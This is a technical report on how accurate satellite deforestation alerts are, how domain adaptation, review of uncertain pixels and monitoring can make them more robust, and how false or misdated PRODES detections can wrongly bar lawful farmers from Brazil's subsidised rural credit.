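In 2021, the Wageningen team that runs the RADD radar system reported a precision of about 98% and a recall of about 95% in the Congo Basin. These are very good results for such a cloudy region, but they apply to disturbances of at least 0.2 hectares, and the team was testing its own system. RADD counts any loss of tree cover, so an alert for a new logging road is correct even where the law treats the land as forest. Precision would be lower if a ministry used the same alerts as evidence of conversion to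 farmland.

*Assessment of Deforestation Detection by Remote Sensing Methods in Tocantins* (2014) shows how local conditions affect these rates. It checked detections in Tocantins, a Brazilian state partly in the Cerrado and partly in the Amazon. False detections came from old clearings, native vegetation and burned land. The study estimated real deforestation at 0.92 hectares per square kilometre in the mostly Cerrado area, where interpreters examined images by eye, and 0.27 in the mostly Amazon area, which DETER covered. A system with the normal year's error rates in the table above would have a precision of 81% in the first area and 55% in the second. The study is too old to describe today's DETER, which uses finer images.

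Results from one country therefore transfer poorly to another. RADD's figures for the Congo Basin, or the Maryland map's figures for Sweden and Finland described earlier, would not show how well either product performs in the dry forests of Bolivia or Zambia. An agency there can estimate at least the precision for its own area from a few hundred well-placed points.

### Errors that vary with terrain and sensor

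A recall figure that is correct for a whole country can still mislead anyone who compares places within it. Clouds gather over mountains and steep slopes cast shadows, so satellites often miss more clearing in the hills than on the plains. People also clear flat land more readily, so the map's errors are related to the differences in clearing that a researcher wants to explain.

For example, suppose a government pays landowners on steep land to keep their forest, and the payments have no effect. Both the steep land and the neighbouring flat land lose 2% of their forest a year. If the map's recall is 40% on steep land and 80% on flat land, it will show losses of 0.8% on the steep land and 1.6% on the flat land, and the programme will appear to have halved deforestation.

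Alix-Garcia and Millimet (2021), in *Remotely Incorrect?*, looked for this kind of error in Mexico by comparing two forest maps. The Mexican government made one from 2011 Landsat 5 images, and the University of Maryland made the other for 2010 from Landsat 7 images. They divided the country into about 80,000 five-by-five-kilometre cells and counted a cell as forested if it had at least 50 hectares of forest. The maps disagreed on about 18% of the cells. On average, forest covered 36% of a cell in the government map and 20% in the Maryland map.

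Part of that gap comes from definitions. The government's map had a minimum area of 50 hectares, and the economists counted a Maryland pixel as forest only if its canopy cover was above 50%. Their main interest, though, was in where the maps disagreed. If *y* is the true forest cover and each map adds its own error *e*, the difference between the maps is

$$(y + e_1) - (y + e_2) = e_1 - e_2$$

Subtracting one map from the other cancels out the true forest cover and leaves the difference between their errors. This difference varied with elevation, slope, forest type and the number of cloud-free images, which would not be expected if both maps' errors were random. On flat land, having 18 usable images instead of the average 7 was associated with about 13 percentage points less disagreement. On land of average steepness, the benefit disappeared. The comparison cannot show which map was wrong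 or detect errors that both maps share.

Alix-Garcia and Millimet then estimated how such errors affect a policy study. If *P* is the true probability of clearing, *a* the share of uncleared places that the map marks and *b* the share of cleared places that it misses, the probability that the map shows clearing is

$$P_{map} = a(1-P) + (1-b)P = a + (1-a-b)P$$

A policy that lowers *P* by 2 percentage points lowers *P<sub>map</sub>* by only 2(1 − *a* − *b*) points. With no false detections and half of all clearing missed, the map would show a reduction of 1 point. This calculation assumes that *a* and *b* are the same everywhere, but the economists let both vary with terrain and cloud.

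They applied their method to a Mexican programme that pays landowners to conserve forest. They estimated that the satellite data missed about half the instances of deforestation and contained almost no false detections. After correcting for these errors, they found that the programme lowered the probability of deforestation by 1.4 percentage points on average. The usual method gave an effect about a third smaller and not statistically different from zero, which might have led a government to cancel a programme that worked.

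The economists had no field data showing which clearings the satellites missed. They inferred the error rates, including the estimate that the map missed half of all instances of deforestation, from the form of their statistical model, and another model could give different rates. They estimated that about 17% of all observations were wrong. If nearly all of those were missed clearings, and missed clearings were half the total, about a third of the observations must have involved some real deforestation. An "instance" is therefore a place with some clearing in a given period, and missing half of the instances does not mean missing half of the cleared hectares.

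Alix-García and Millimet's criticism of common practice holds whatever the exact share is. Many researchers try to correct the bias by adding slope, elevation or cloud cover to an ordinary regression. In simulations where Alix-García and Millimet knew the true effect, this left the bias in place. Adding slope, for example, accounts for its effect on clearing but not for its effect on whether the satellite detects the clearing. In the published version, Alix-García and Millimet (2023) again conclude that geography and the characteristics of the raw images can both cause deforestation to be systematically underreported, and that modelling these causes can limit the bias.

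Even when a policy is assigned at random, estimates of its effect remain biased if the map's errors are related to the policy, according to *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, a study that collected new reference data on deforestation in Africa. For instance, payments assigned by lottery might lead some owners to clear in patches too small for the satellite to detect. The map would then miss more clearing on the paid farms than on the others, and the payments would seem to work better than they did. In an application to gold mining in Africa, correcting for measurement error reduced the estimated forest loss and widened the margin of error.

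Most such corrections require representative reference data, so a study needs to sample each place it compares instead of relying on one national figure. A ministry that wants to know whether a programme worked would draw one sample inside the programme area and another outside it, then estimate how much forest was cleared in each area. If the samples have few points, a single missed clearing again carries a lot of weight, now in both estimates.

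## Methods that make detection more robust

When a sample shows that a map has too many errors in one region, the most reliable remedy is to label clearings there and retrain the model. Labelling is slow and takes skilled interpreters, so researchers have looked for methods that need few or no local labels. Domain adaptation trains a model without local labels, using labelled images from one region, the source, and unlabelled images from another, the target.

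### Translating images from one region into the look of another

One form of adaptation changes the images. De Moura and colleagues describe an earlier method by Soto Vega and colleagues that uses a technique called CycleGAN to make target images resemble source images. A model trained in the source region then receives images similar to those it was trained on.

CycleGAN trains one network, *G*, to convert target images into the source style, and another, *F*, to convert source images into the target style. Two more networks learn to distinguish converted images from real ones, and training adjusts *G* and *F* until the converted images pass as real. A further penalty measures how much an image changes after a round trip:

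$$L_{cycle} = \text{mean}\,|F(G(x)) - x| + \text{mean}\,|G(F(y)) - y|$$

Here *x* is a target image and *y* a source image. The penalty helps keep rivers, roads and field edges in place, but it does not guarantee that forest stays forest. Suppose that 20% of source images contain fresh clearing and only 5% of target images do. The converted images will resemble the source collection more closely if *G* adds bare soil to some standing forest, and *F* can learn to remove that soil when it converts the images back. The deforestation model would then mark clearings that do not exist. If clearing is more common in the target images, *G* may erase real clearings.

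### Training features that do not reveal the region

A domain-adversarial network leaves the images as they are and changes the features that the model extracts from them. An encoder turns each image pair into features, and a label predictor turns the features into a map of clearing. A domain classifier uses the same features to predict which region the images came from. The label predictor trains only on source images, because only they have labels, while the domain classifier trains on both regions. The encoder's training minimises

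$$E = L_{label} - \lambda L_{domain}$$

where *L<sub>label</sub>* is the error of the clearing map and *L<sub>domain</sub>* is the error of the domain classifier. Because of the minus sign, the encoder does better when its features make the regions hard to tell apart. If overall greenness is enough to separate Pará from Maranhão, for example, training pushes the encoder towards signs of clearing that look similar in both. The weight λ starts at zero, since an untrained domain classifier gives no useful guidance. With de Moura and colleagues' settings, it rises towards 0.85.

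They tested this method on the Landsat images from the three-site experiment. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. For the fourth column, the network also trained on unlabelled images from the test site, and for the fifth, on unlabelled images from both other sites.

| Trained in | Tested in | No adaptation | Adapted to test site | Adapted to both other sites | Local training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
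| Maranhão | Pará | 70.3% | 68.8% | 69.3% | 81.0% |
| Maranhão | Rondônia | 47.3% | 59.1% | 58.5% | 68.0% |
| Pará | Maranhão | 51.2% | 59.8% | 56.4% | 78.8% |
| Pará | Rondônia | 20.9% | 31.8% | 36.3% | 68.0% |
| Rondônia | Maranhão | 65.4% | 59.7% | 67.0% | 78.8% |
| Rondônia | Pará | 40.8% | 57.1% | 57.7% | 81.0% |

Adapting to the test site raised the average score from 49% to 56%, closing about a quarter of the gap to local training. It helped most where the unadapted network performed poorly, but it lowered the score in two of the six pairs. Adapting to both sites raised the average to 57.5% and removed the drop in Maranhão for the network from Rondônia. But scores for that pair varied by almost 8 points between runs, and adapting to both sites improved scores statistically significantly over no adaptation in only three of the six pairs.

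With adaptation, as without it, adding a second region's labels did not always help. For Maranhão, where labels from Pará and Rondônia together had nearly matched local training, adaptation made no real difference (77.3%). For Rondônia, Maranhão's labels alone with adaptation gave the best result (59.1%), and adding Pará's labels lowered it to about 53%. For Pará, Maranhão's labels alone gave about 70% with or without adaptation, while adding Rondônia's gave 68% at best. The best method was different at every site, so an agency would need local test labels to find out which one suited its forest.

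### Rare clearing and weighted sampling

Both kinds of adaptation make two collections of images more alike, which causes problems when one collection contains more clearing than the other. Ortega Adarme and colleagues used Sentinel-2 images of four Brazilian sites, where new clearing covered between 0.95% and 1.86% of the pixels. In the source region, engineers can use the labels to pick training patches that contain clearing. They have no labels for the target region, and patches chosen there at random show almost only standing forest. The domain classifier can then tell the regions apart by the presence of clearing, so the encoder reduces its loss by discarding the features that reveal clearing.

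Ortega Adarme and colleagues addressed this by automatically making rough labels for the target. One algorithm measured the size and direction of each pixel's change between the two images, and another measured how much the local structure had changed. Choosing patches in which both algorithms marked at least 2% of the pixels, or about 3.3 hectares, gave the best results in most pairs. With random patches, an example map from Pará remained about as noisy as it was without adaptation. However, the rough labels mark change of any kind, so in a seasonal forest this method may select patches of leafless trees.

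In her doctoral thesis, *Domain Adaptation for Deforestation Detection in Remote Sensing*, Ortega Adarme (2025) added weighted sampling, which estimates how common each type of patch is in the training data and draws the rare types more often. In a simple version, if 5 of 100 patches contain clearing, each of those 5 gets 19 times the weight of each other patch, so clearing appears in half of the draws instead of one in twenty.

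Weighted sampling raised F1 by about 2 to 3 points in almost all cases, which is roughly how much scores varied between runs. The table shows approximate results for Maranhão, the hardest of the four sites, using the better of two adaptation methods for each source.

| Trained in | No adaptation | Adapted | Adapted with weighted sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pará | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Mato Grosso | 32% | 46% | 48% |
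| Rondônia | 18% | 28% | 31% |

Local training gave 76%. Even the largest gain, 16 points, therefore left the adapted network far behind.

How well the method works also depends on which features the domain classifier receives. One of Ortega Adarme's networks has an encoder for features that the regions share and another for features specific to each region. Adapting this network from Maranhão to Mato Grosso lowered F1 by 2 points when the domain classifier received both sets of features, but raised it by 8 points when the classifier received only the shared ones.

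Little could be gained in Rondônia, because networks trained in the other three states already scored between 78% and 84% there, compared with 85% for a network trained locally. The network trained in Pará scored 83.7%, whereas one trained in Pará for de Moura and colleagues' Landsat experiment scored 20.9% in Rondônia. The two experiments used different satellites, years, scenes and networks, so a gain reported for one transfer from Pará to Rondônia may not recur in another.

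### Longer image series

A model that compares two images depends heavily on conditions on those two days. If haze or missing leaves affect one in ten images of a given spot, and each image is affected independently, a pair has a 19% chance of including an affected image. A network that receives twelve images can compare the affected ones with many clear ones, and the chance that at least half are affected is only about 0.05%. A long drought can raise that chance by affecting many images in a row.

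Ortega, Wittich and colleagues (2023), in *Using Time Series Image Data to Improve the Generalization Capabilities*, tested this idea in different areas of the Amazon, using Sentinel-2 time series and PRODES labels. The image dates did not have to match the label dates, which makes it easier to use whatever clear images exist. They report that using the time series substantially improved accuracy. The experiment does not show how well the method would work in the dry forests of Africa or Asia, where seasonal change is stronger.

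Newer systems, including DIST-ALERT-S1, use long series of radar images. Seint, Chhatkuli and Atwood (2026), in *A Two-Stage Cascade for Near-Real-Time Forest Anomaly Detection*, compare each new cross-polarised Sentinel-1 reading with readings from the same season in earlier years, so that the normal cycle of wet and dry months does not look like forest loss. They use a robust z-score, which in its usual form is

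$$z = \frac{x - median}{1.48 \times MAD}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of past readings from their own median. Suppose the readings from earlier dry seasons were −13.9, −13.6, −13.0, −12.7 and −12.4 decibels. The median is −13.0 and the MAD is 0.6, so a new reading of −16.0 has a z-score of about −3.4. One odd past reading could distort an average but barely affects the median.

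A pixel that fails this test goes to a second check. Seint and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, on patches of forest known to be undisturbed, so it needs no labelled clearings. Their system compares the structure of the compressed patches before it confirms an alert. The check adds no delay because it does not need another satellite pass. But both stages use the same radar data, so both could in principle mistake an unusually dry canopy for a clearing.

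Images taken after a clearing provide stronger evidence that the trees are gone than older images do, but waiting for them delays the alert. Older images can be added without delaying it.

### Waiting for a second observation

A system can avoid many false detections by requiring more than one satellite pass to mark the same land as cleared. Suppose people have cleared 1,000 hectares of a million-hectare forest, and each radar pass marks 80% of the cleared land and 0.5% of the standing forest as cleared. If passes are twelve days apart and their errors are independent, the possible rules for confirming a detection compare as follows.

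| Rule | Recall | Wrongly marked | Precision | Average time from clearing to alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass marks the land | 80% | 4,995 ha | 14% | 6 days |
| First two passes both mark it | 64% | 25 ha | 96% | 18 days |
| Any two of the first four mark it | 97% | 149 ha | 87% | 23 days |

Requiring a detection in both of the first two passes nearly eliminates false detections but misses more than a third of the clearing. Requiring a detection in any two of four passes catches most of the clearing the first rule misses, but takes about five days longer and is somewhat less precise.

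These figures are too optimistic when the cause of an error persists. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,995 hectares are standing forest whose radar signal stays low for two months because the canopy is dry. Every pass marks that land, which lowers the two-pass rule's precision from 96% to 39%. Further radar passes would not help until it rained.

### Combining radar and optical images

An optical image can expose such an error, because trees that have kept their leaves still look green. The simplest way to combine the two sensors is to run separate systems and compare their alerts. If the optical system finds 70% of clearing and the radar system 80%, and their misses are independent, then at least one of them finds

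$$1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 94\%$$

and both find 56%. An agency that acts on either alert misses little but inherits the false detections of both systems. If it insists on both, it avoids most false detections but has to wait for a clear day, which in the cloudiest months can take longer than the clearing itself. The merged layer on Global Forest Watch avoids this choice by issuing an alert when one system detects a loss and raising its confidence if another agrees.

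Engineers can also give a single network both optical and radar images. The network can then combine signs that would be too weak on their own, such as slight falls in greenness and backscatter. But a network that always had a clear optical image during training may fail when cloud covers one, so its training should include examples with the optical bands blanked out. Konishi and Pedrini call cloud one of the main challenges for deforestation detection and a less explored line of research.

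### Pretrained features and a few local labels

Some developers now combine different kinds of data in advance and publish the result as features for every place on land. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that does this, intended for mapping where labels are scarce. According to *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026), which tested its use in farming, the model was trained on about 3 billion observations, including optical, radar, laser and climate data. It summarises each 10-metre pixel in 64 numbers a year.

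An analyst can feed these numbers into a simple classifier instead of training a neural network. A linear classifier with 64 inputs has 65 values to fit, while de Moura and colleagues' DeepLabv3+ has more than 54 million, so the linear classifier can work with far fewer labels.

AlphaEarth's developers report that its features performed best in every application they tested. The later study *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial validation narrows their advantage* (2026) found a smaller benefit over ordinary Sentinel features when a buffer separated training and test areas, which suggests that the lead can depend on the test. That study mapped old-growth forest, so the benefit for detecting clearing could be larger or smaller.

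The public features are also unsuitable for alerts because they come as yearly layers, which cover 2017 to 2024 in the release that *Harvesting AlphaEarth* describes. A yearly map made from them may also miss some clearing late in the year. If someone fells a forest in late November, the land is bare for only about a tenth of the year that the features summarise.

*Forest-Chat* (2026), which describes a system for asking questions about forest-change images in ordinary language, shows how much local labels matter. Its developers trained several change-detection networks on 30-metre images and applied them to images with pixels smaller than a metre. Without local labels, the performance of nearly all the networks collapsed. A method that needed no training reached a mean overlap of 55% between its map and the reference, averaged over changed and unchanged land. For comparison, if 5% of the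 land had changed, a map showing no change would score 47.5%. The networks improved quickly once they were trained on labels from the new images, and the developers conclude that at least a modest amount of local labelling is necessary.

Which images are labelled matters as well as how many. Li, Brandt and colleagues (2024), in *Get Your Embedding Space in Order*, trained models of tree height, tree count and tree cover in Denmark and France, then adapted them to Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. They divided the range of values into equal intervals and labelled the same small number of images from each, so that rare values were represented. Five images from each of ten intervals, for instance, would require 50 labels. Where the countries differed most, the better methods inferred each new image's value from its similarity to other local images, including the labelled ones. An agency monitoring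 deforestation could similarly spread its labels over fresh clearings, burned forest, leafless forest and harvested plantations, since 50 patches chosen at random might not include any clearings.

Published figures for how many labels a deforestation model needs are hard to find, but the three-site experiment gives a rough upper limit. Its local networks trained on about a fifth to a quarter of each site. If clearing was evenly spread, their training data included about 1,700 hectares of labelled clearing in Maranhão, 1,900 in Pará and 4,100 in Rondônia. That equals about 185, 215 and 450 clearings of nine hectares each. These networks trained from scratch, so a network that starts from pretrained features should need fewer labels. The agency also needs labels for testing.

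### Referring doubtful cases to a person

Instead of labelling more land in advance, an agency can have interpreters check the parts of each map where the model is least certain. De Moura and colleagues adopted this approach from Martinez and colleagues, who had tested it within a single region. They trained five networks from different random starting points and calculated an uncertainty score for each pixel:

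$$H = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_k \ln \mu_k$$

Here *K* is the number of networks and *μ<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of clearing according to network *k*. If all five networks give 0.5, the score is 0.35, and if all give 0.99, it is 0.01. Because the formula averages the networks' separate scores, the result can be low even when the networks disagree, as when two give 0.99 and three give 0.01 and the score is only 0.03.

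Researchers simulated a review by replacing the model's output with the PRODES label on the 3% of land with the highest scores. The table shows F1 scores for networks without adaptation.

| Trained in | Tested in | All land | Confident 97% | Uncertain 3% | All land after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maranhão | Pará | 70.3% | 78.0% | 48.6% | 84.3% |
| Maranhão | Rondônia | 47.3% | 47.8% | 45.7% | 57.9% |
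| Pará | Maranhão | 51.2% | 56.7% | 9.0% | 57.7% |
| Pará | Rondônia | 20.9% | 19.1% | 28.9% | 30.0% |
| Rondônia | Maranhão | 65.4% | 71.7% | 41.9% | 77.0% |
| Rondônia | Pará | 40.8% | 37.6% | 48.9% | 58.1% |

Review added between 6.5 and 17 points. For adapted networks, the gain was about 7 to 15.5 points according to the article's tables, but 6 to 12 according to its text. With review, the network from Maranhão scored higher in Pará than a local network without review.

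The simulation makes review look like less work and more accurate than it would be. It assumes that the reviewer always agrees with the reference data, but real interpreters sometimes disagree with it. Three per cent of the land is also a large area to inspect. At the Pará site, where 4.3% of the scored land was newly cleared, it equals about 70% of the area cleared that year. Across the whole Amazon, where about 0.4% of the land was newly cleared in 2022, it would be more than seven times the area cleared that year. De Moura and colleagues found that reviewing the first 1% of land brought the most improvement for the effort, so a smaller review may be the better choice.

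Uncertainty scores are least useful where the model performs worst. For the network moved from Pará to Rondônia, F1 was lower on the confident land than on the uncertain land. The comparison is partly unfair because F1 tends to be higher where clearing is more common, and uncertain pixels probably include more clearing. But even after a perfect reviewer had corrected every error on the uncertain land, F1 for the whole site was only 30%, so most of the errors were in places where the networks were confident. Like the decision trees described earlier, the five networks had trained on the same data and could make the same mistakes. An agency should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of confident results. If 20 of 200 sampled polygons are wrong, about 10% of all confident polygons probably are too.

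Ortega Adarme instead used uncertainty to predict, without labels, how well a model will transfer. She measured how much five networks disagreed in the source and target regions, and compared the difference with the difference in F1. Across twelve pairs of regions, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.89, depending on the method. Much of this correlation comes from the three pairs tested in Maranhão, where both differences were very large. Among the other nine pairs, her published figures for networks without adaptation give a correlation of only about 0.5. Her measure also ignores whether F1 rose or fell, so the network from Mato Grosso, which scored 10.5 points higher in Pará than at home, is treated the same as one that lost 10.5 points. Disagreement between networks can therefore help identify an extreme mismatch, but it is a poor guide to smaller ones.

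### Upkeep after release

A model's accuracy can fall after an agency releases it, as the forest, the satellites and the clearing methods change. The most direct check is to have interpreters label a new random sample of alerts each season without seeing the model's confidence. With 150 alerts, the margin of error for precision is about 5 or 6 percentage points, small enough to notice a fall from 90% to 80%. The agency also needs a smaller sample of land without alerts, concentrated near roads and existing clearings, to find clearings the model missed. If it retrains the model only on alerts that inspectors have checked, the new training data will never include those missed clearings.

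The agency should test the current model on each season's labels before adding them to the training data for the next model. Otherwise, the agency would be testing the new model on its own training data.

Between samples, a program can watch the input images for sudden changes. One common measure, the population stability index, compares the present distribution of a value with its distribution in a reference period:

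$$PSI = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of pixels in range *i* during the reference period and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share now. Suppose that in past Augusts, 5% of a set of permanent forest pixels had an NDVI below 0.6, 25% were between 0.6 and 0.8, and 70% were above 0.8. If the shares this August are 15%, 35% and 50%, the index is 0.21. Banks, which use the index to monitor credit models, often treat values above 0.1 as worth investigating and values above 0.25 as a major shift. The reference should come from the same month, or every dry season will trigger a warning.

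This check would have caught the offset that ESA added to Sentinel-2 images in 2022, because nearly all forest pixels would have moved to a lower range at the same time. The timing also helps identify the cause, since new processing software takes effect overnight while a drought spreads over weeks. The agency still needs the labelled samples to detect a change in the labelling rule.

When the algorithm changes, the agency should also run the new version on old images. Suppose the old version recorded 1,000 square kilometres of clearing in 2024 and the new one records 1,200 in 2025, so the published series shows a 20% rise. If the new version finds 1,150 in the 2024 images, the rise on a consistent basis is only 4%. Where reprocessing every year is too expensive, running both versions on two or three years of images would still show how much the new algorithm changes the figures, although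 a correction based on those years may not be accurate for years covered by older satellites.

### Cost, delay and labels

Gains from different studies are hard to rank. Konishi and Pedrini note that there is no standard dataset, and they don't treat their own F1 score of 80.4% as directly comparable with the scores above 84% they mention for newer models. The F1 figures in the table below are gains over an unadapted network from another site. They can be compared with each other because they all come from de Moura and colleagues' three sites.

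| Method | Local labels needed for training | Delay to each alert or map | Main cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial adaptation to the test site | None | None | Retraining for each region | −6 to +16 F1 points |
| Review of the most uncertain 3% | None | Time for the review | Interpreters for every map | +6.5 to +17 F1 points |
| Local training from scratch | Equivalent of 185 to 450 nine-hectare clearings | None once trained | Interpreters before release | +11 to +47 F1 points |
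| Second radar pass | None | 12 days with one satellite | Later inspections | Precision from 14% to 96%, recall from 80% to 64% (hypothetical example) |
| Longer image history | Same as for image pairs | None | More storage and computing | Substantial, according to Ortega and colleagues |
| Yearly pretrained features | Probably fewer than for training from scratch | Up to a year or more | Little computing for the user | Not established for clearing |

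Local labels brought the largest gain in every pair except one. The exception was in Pará, where reviewing the output of the network from Maranhão did slightly better than training a new network. An agency also pays mainly once to label a few hundred clearings, but it pays reviewers for every map. Adaptation is more useful to an agency that cannot yet label its own forest but can check a small local sample before relying on the result. The check is needed because adaptation made two of the six networks worse.

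## How false detections lead to wrongful sanctions

Retraining and review reduce false detections but do not eliminate them, and the rest cause harm when an official, bank or buyer acts on the map. In April 2026, Brazil began requiring banks to check farms against PRODES before granting subsidised loans. It postponed the requirement six weeks later, after farm groups complained that it was blocking loans to lawful farmers.

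A lawful landholder can be flagged when nobody cleared the land, when the clearing happened before the rule's cut-off date, when it happened on a neighbour's land, or when an environmental agency had authorised it. Farm groups often call all four cases "false positives", but better detection would help only where the map shows a clearing that never happened or gives a real one the wrong date.

### The rural-credit rule

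Brazil's National Monetary Council (CMN) sets the conditions for subsidised farm loans. In December 2024, it approved a rule that makes banks check whether anyone has cleared native vegetation on a farm since 31 July 2019.

Banks don't examine satellite images themselves. The environment ministry overlays PRODES polygons on the farm boundaries in the CAR, Brazil's rural land register, adds up the overlap since the cut-off and publishes a list, as MMA's *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia* explains. The ministry lists a farm if the total exceeds the limit for its biome:

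| Biome | Clearing tolerated per farm since 31 July 2019 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | 6.25 ha |
| Cerrado and Pantanal | 5 ha |
| Atlantic Forest, Pampa and Caatinga | 2 ha |

A farm that spans more than one biome gets the highest of the limits that apply to it. A farm gets no tolerance if its CAR entry is suspended or cancelled or if it is under a current embargo, according to *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (Ministério da Fazenda, 2025), the finance ministry's proposal to the council. The ministry calls the limits transitional and justifies the Amazon figure by the minimum area that PRODES maps.

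Small mapping errors are more likely to put a large farm on the list than a small one because the limits are fixed areas. Suppose PRODES wrongly marks 0.01% of a farm's native vegetation as cleared each year. Over seven years, a Cerrado farm with 2,000 hectares of native vegetation would accumulate 1.4 hectares of false clearing, well below the limit. A farm with 10,000 hectares would accumulate 7 hectares and go on the list.

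The owner of a listed farm can still get a loan by showing a clearing permit, a plan to restore or regularise the land, or a technical report stating that nobody cleared the land after the cut-off. If the owner has none of these, the bank must refuse subsidised credit for the area. The rule exempts loans that banks make from their own unrestricted funds. Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, criticises that exemption because those loans also receive tax benefits.

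The council has changed the starting date twice. The date varies with the farm's size in fiscal modules, a unit that ranges from 5 to 110 hectares depending on the municipality.

| Date of decision | Over 15 modules | 4 to 15 modules | Up to 4 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 1 April 2026 | 1 April 2026 | 4 January 2027 |
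| 12 May 2026 | 4 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 3 January 2028 |

The rule therefore applied only to farms over four modules, and only from 1 April to 12 May 2026. Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) set the latest dates and also gives land-reform settlements and traditional communities with a collective CAR entry until January 2028.

The finance ministry had a practical reason to start with large farms. A University of São Paulo group overlaid PRODES on the CAR and found that 85% of the farms the rule might block were smaller than four modules but accounted for only 33% of the clearing. Starting with the other 15% would cover two-thirds of the cleared area. The researchers lacked some of the permits that state agencies had issued, so these figures don't separate legal from illegal clearing.

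The May decision also let banks accept more kinds of documents, including agreements with state agencies to regularise a farm. Agência Brasil's *CMN adia bloqueio ambiental no crédito rural para 2027* reports that farmers whose applications banks had refused since April could apply again. The cut-off did not change. Legal 500's *Regularidade ambiental como condição de crédito* (2026), a legal overview from November, notes that the list is already public and that banks may adopt stricter policies of their own. A flagged farmer could therefore have trouble borrowing before the rule returns.

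### Land that nobody cleared

False detections, such as leafless trees or harvested plantations marked as cleared forest, can put a farm on the list even though its native vegetation is intact. Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026) give examples in *Nota Técnica CNA Nº 09/2026*, written on behalf of CNA, Brazil's main farm confederation. PRODES reportedly flagged farmers who had removed an old orchard, prepared fallow land for planting, or replaced eucalyptus with coffee. Some lost access to credit and farm insurance while they tried to prove the mistake.

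PRODES should not record the removal of an orchard or a eucalyptus stand as deforestation unless its baseline map is wrong. Outside the Amazon, that map shows land cleared by 2000. If an interpreter mistakenly mapped an orchard as native woodland, the orchard's removal in 2022 could look like new clearing.

Fallow land is harder to judge because native plants do grow back on it. The Forest Code, Brazil's main law on native vegetation, allows farmers to rest land for up to five years, so whether a detection is false can depend on when they last used the land. CNA doesn't identify the farms or say how many there were. Its examples are plausible, but they don't show how common such errors are.

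Errors of this kind may now make up a larger share of new detections in the Amazon, because clearing has fallen further. Sampi's *Amazônia e cerrado têm menor desmatamento já registrado* (2026) reports that PRODES recorded 3,335 square kilometres of clearing there in the year to July 2026, 71% less than in 2022. If false detections made up 5% of the total in 2022, as assumed earlier, and the mislabelled area has not changed, they would make up about 17% in 2026.

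Vegetation can also disappear without anyone clearing it. MapBiomas advises banks not to refuse credit because of natural losses, such as those from landslides and floods.

### Clearing with the wrong date

PRODES dates a clearing only to the interval between two yearly images, so it can place the clearing on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose two consecutive images of a farm date from 20 June 2019 and 5 July 2020. If the owner cleared ten hectares on 10 July 2019, three weeks before the cut-off, the clearing first appears in the 2020 image, so PRODES assigns it to 2020 and the farm goes on the list. The owner can prove the true date only with other evidence, such as a satellite image from late July 2019.

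Using the image date published with each polygon, as Almeida and colleagues recommend, would not help this farmer, because that date is also after the cut-off. A similar problem arises when a small clearing from before the cut-off grows past the minimum mapping area afterwards, and PRODES then records the whole clearing as new.

Clearing from before July 2019 may be illegal. Under the Forest Code, the key date is 22 July 2008, so someone who cleared land without a permit in 2015 passes the credit check but may still owe a fine or have to restore the land.

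### A neighbour's clearing

Landholders mostly draw their own boundaries in the CAR, without an official survey. PRODES polygons also have positional errors, because interpreters map at a scale of 1:75,000. If the boundary and the clearing are misaligned, part of a neighbour's clearing falls inside the wrong farm:

$$overlap\ (ha) = \frac{shared\ edge\ (m) \times displacement\ (m)}{10{,}000}$$

If a clearing runs 1.2 kilometres along the boundary, a displacement of 60 metres puts 7.2 hectares on the neighbour's record, which is more than the Amazon limit. The same displacement reaches the Cerrado limit along a shared edge of 833 metres, and the Atlantic Forest limit along 333 metres.

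INPE allows for this error. Its analysts draw a strip 60 metres wide, equal to two Landsat pixels, along the inside of the farm boundary. If the overlap lies entirely within that strip, they treat it as a mapping discrepancy. Almeida and colleagues write that nobody should use such an overlap to justify an inspection, an embargo or a refusal of credit.

The environment ministry's method doesn't include this 60-metre margin. The ministry describes a "simple intersection" of the two maps, with no significant changes to either. A farm could therefore appear on the credit list because of an overlap that INPE says banks should ignore. The ministry refers disputes about polygons to INPE, but INPE doesn't review overlaps within the margin, so the farmer may have to persuade the bank by showing it INPE's guide. With a small software change, the ministry could remove these overlaps before publishing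 the list.

The hectare limits already prevent some boundary errors from triggering sanctions, but they don't account for whether six hectares lie in the middle of a farm or in a thin strip along its edge. MapBiomas suggests that banks set a minimum overlap suited to each region. It also recommends separate procedures for settlements and communities with a collective CAR entry, where seven hectares cleared by one family could otherwise block credit for a hundred others.

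### Authorised clearing

PRODES includes authorised clearing, and Brazil's environment ministry (MMA) doesn't remove such clearing from its list. The MMA states that an overlap with PRODES data creates no presumption of illegality, because legality also depends on permits and the law that applies to the land.

The University of São Paulo group found that some state permits are missing from federal databases, which makes it difficult to apply the obvious remedy of checking the list against permits before banks see it. Until the records are complete, even a perfect deforestation map would flag farmers who had cleared land legally.

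### The arguments over the burden of proof

On 15 April 2026, CNA asked Brazil's Supreme Federal Court to suspend the credit resolutions as part of a case it had brought in 2025 against a decree on environmental penalties. Brasil 247's *Agronegócio recorre ao STF contra bloqueio de crédito rural para quem desmatar* quotes CNA's argument that the rule presumes guilt and lets farmers prove their innocence only after the penalty. CNA also objects that banks have no deadline for examining a farmer's documents, which matters when farmers need a loan before planting.

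Goulart and colleagues argue that the credit rule reverses the burden of proof. The Forest Code requires an environmental agency to identify an offence and give the landholder a chance to respond, whereas the credit rule requires the farmer to collect documents to answer a flag. That flag may come from an unchecked boundary, because the agencies are supposed to check CAR entries but, according to CNA, have analysed only 7.2% of them.

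Both large farms and family farmers have objected. *Governo federal adia para 2027 regras ambientais que travavam crédito rural* (Pastl and Loeblein, 2026) reports that Rio Grande do Sul's federation of family farmers and its main farm federation supported postponing the environmental rules on rural credit until 2027.

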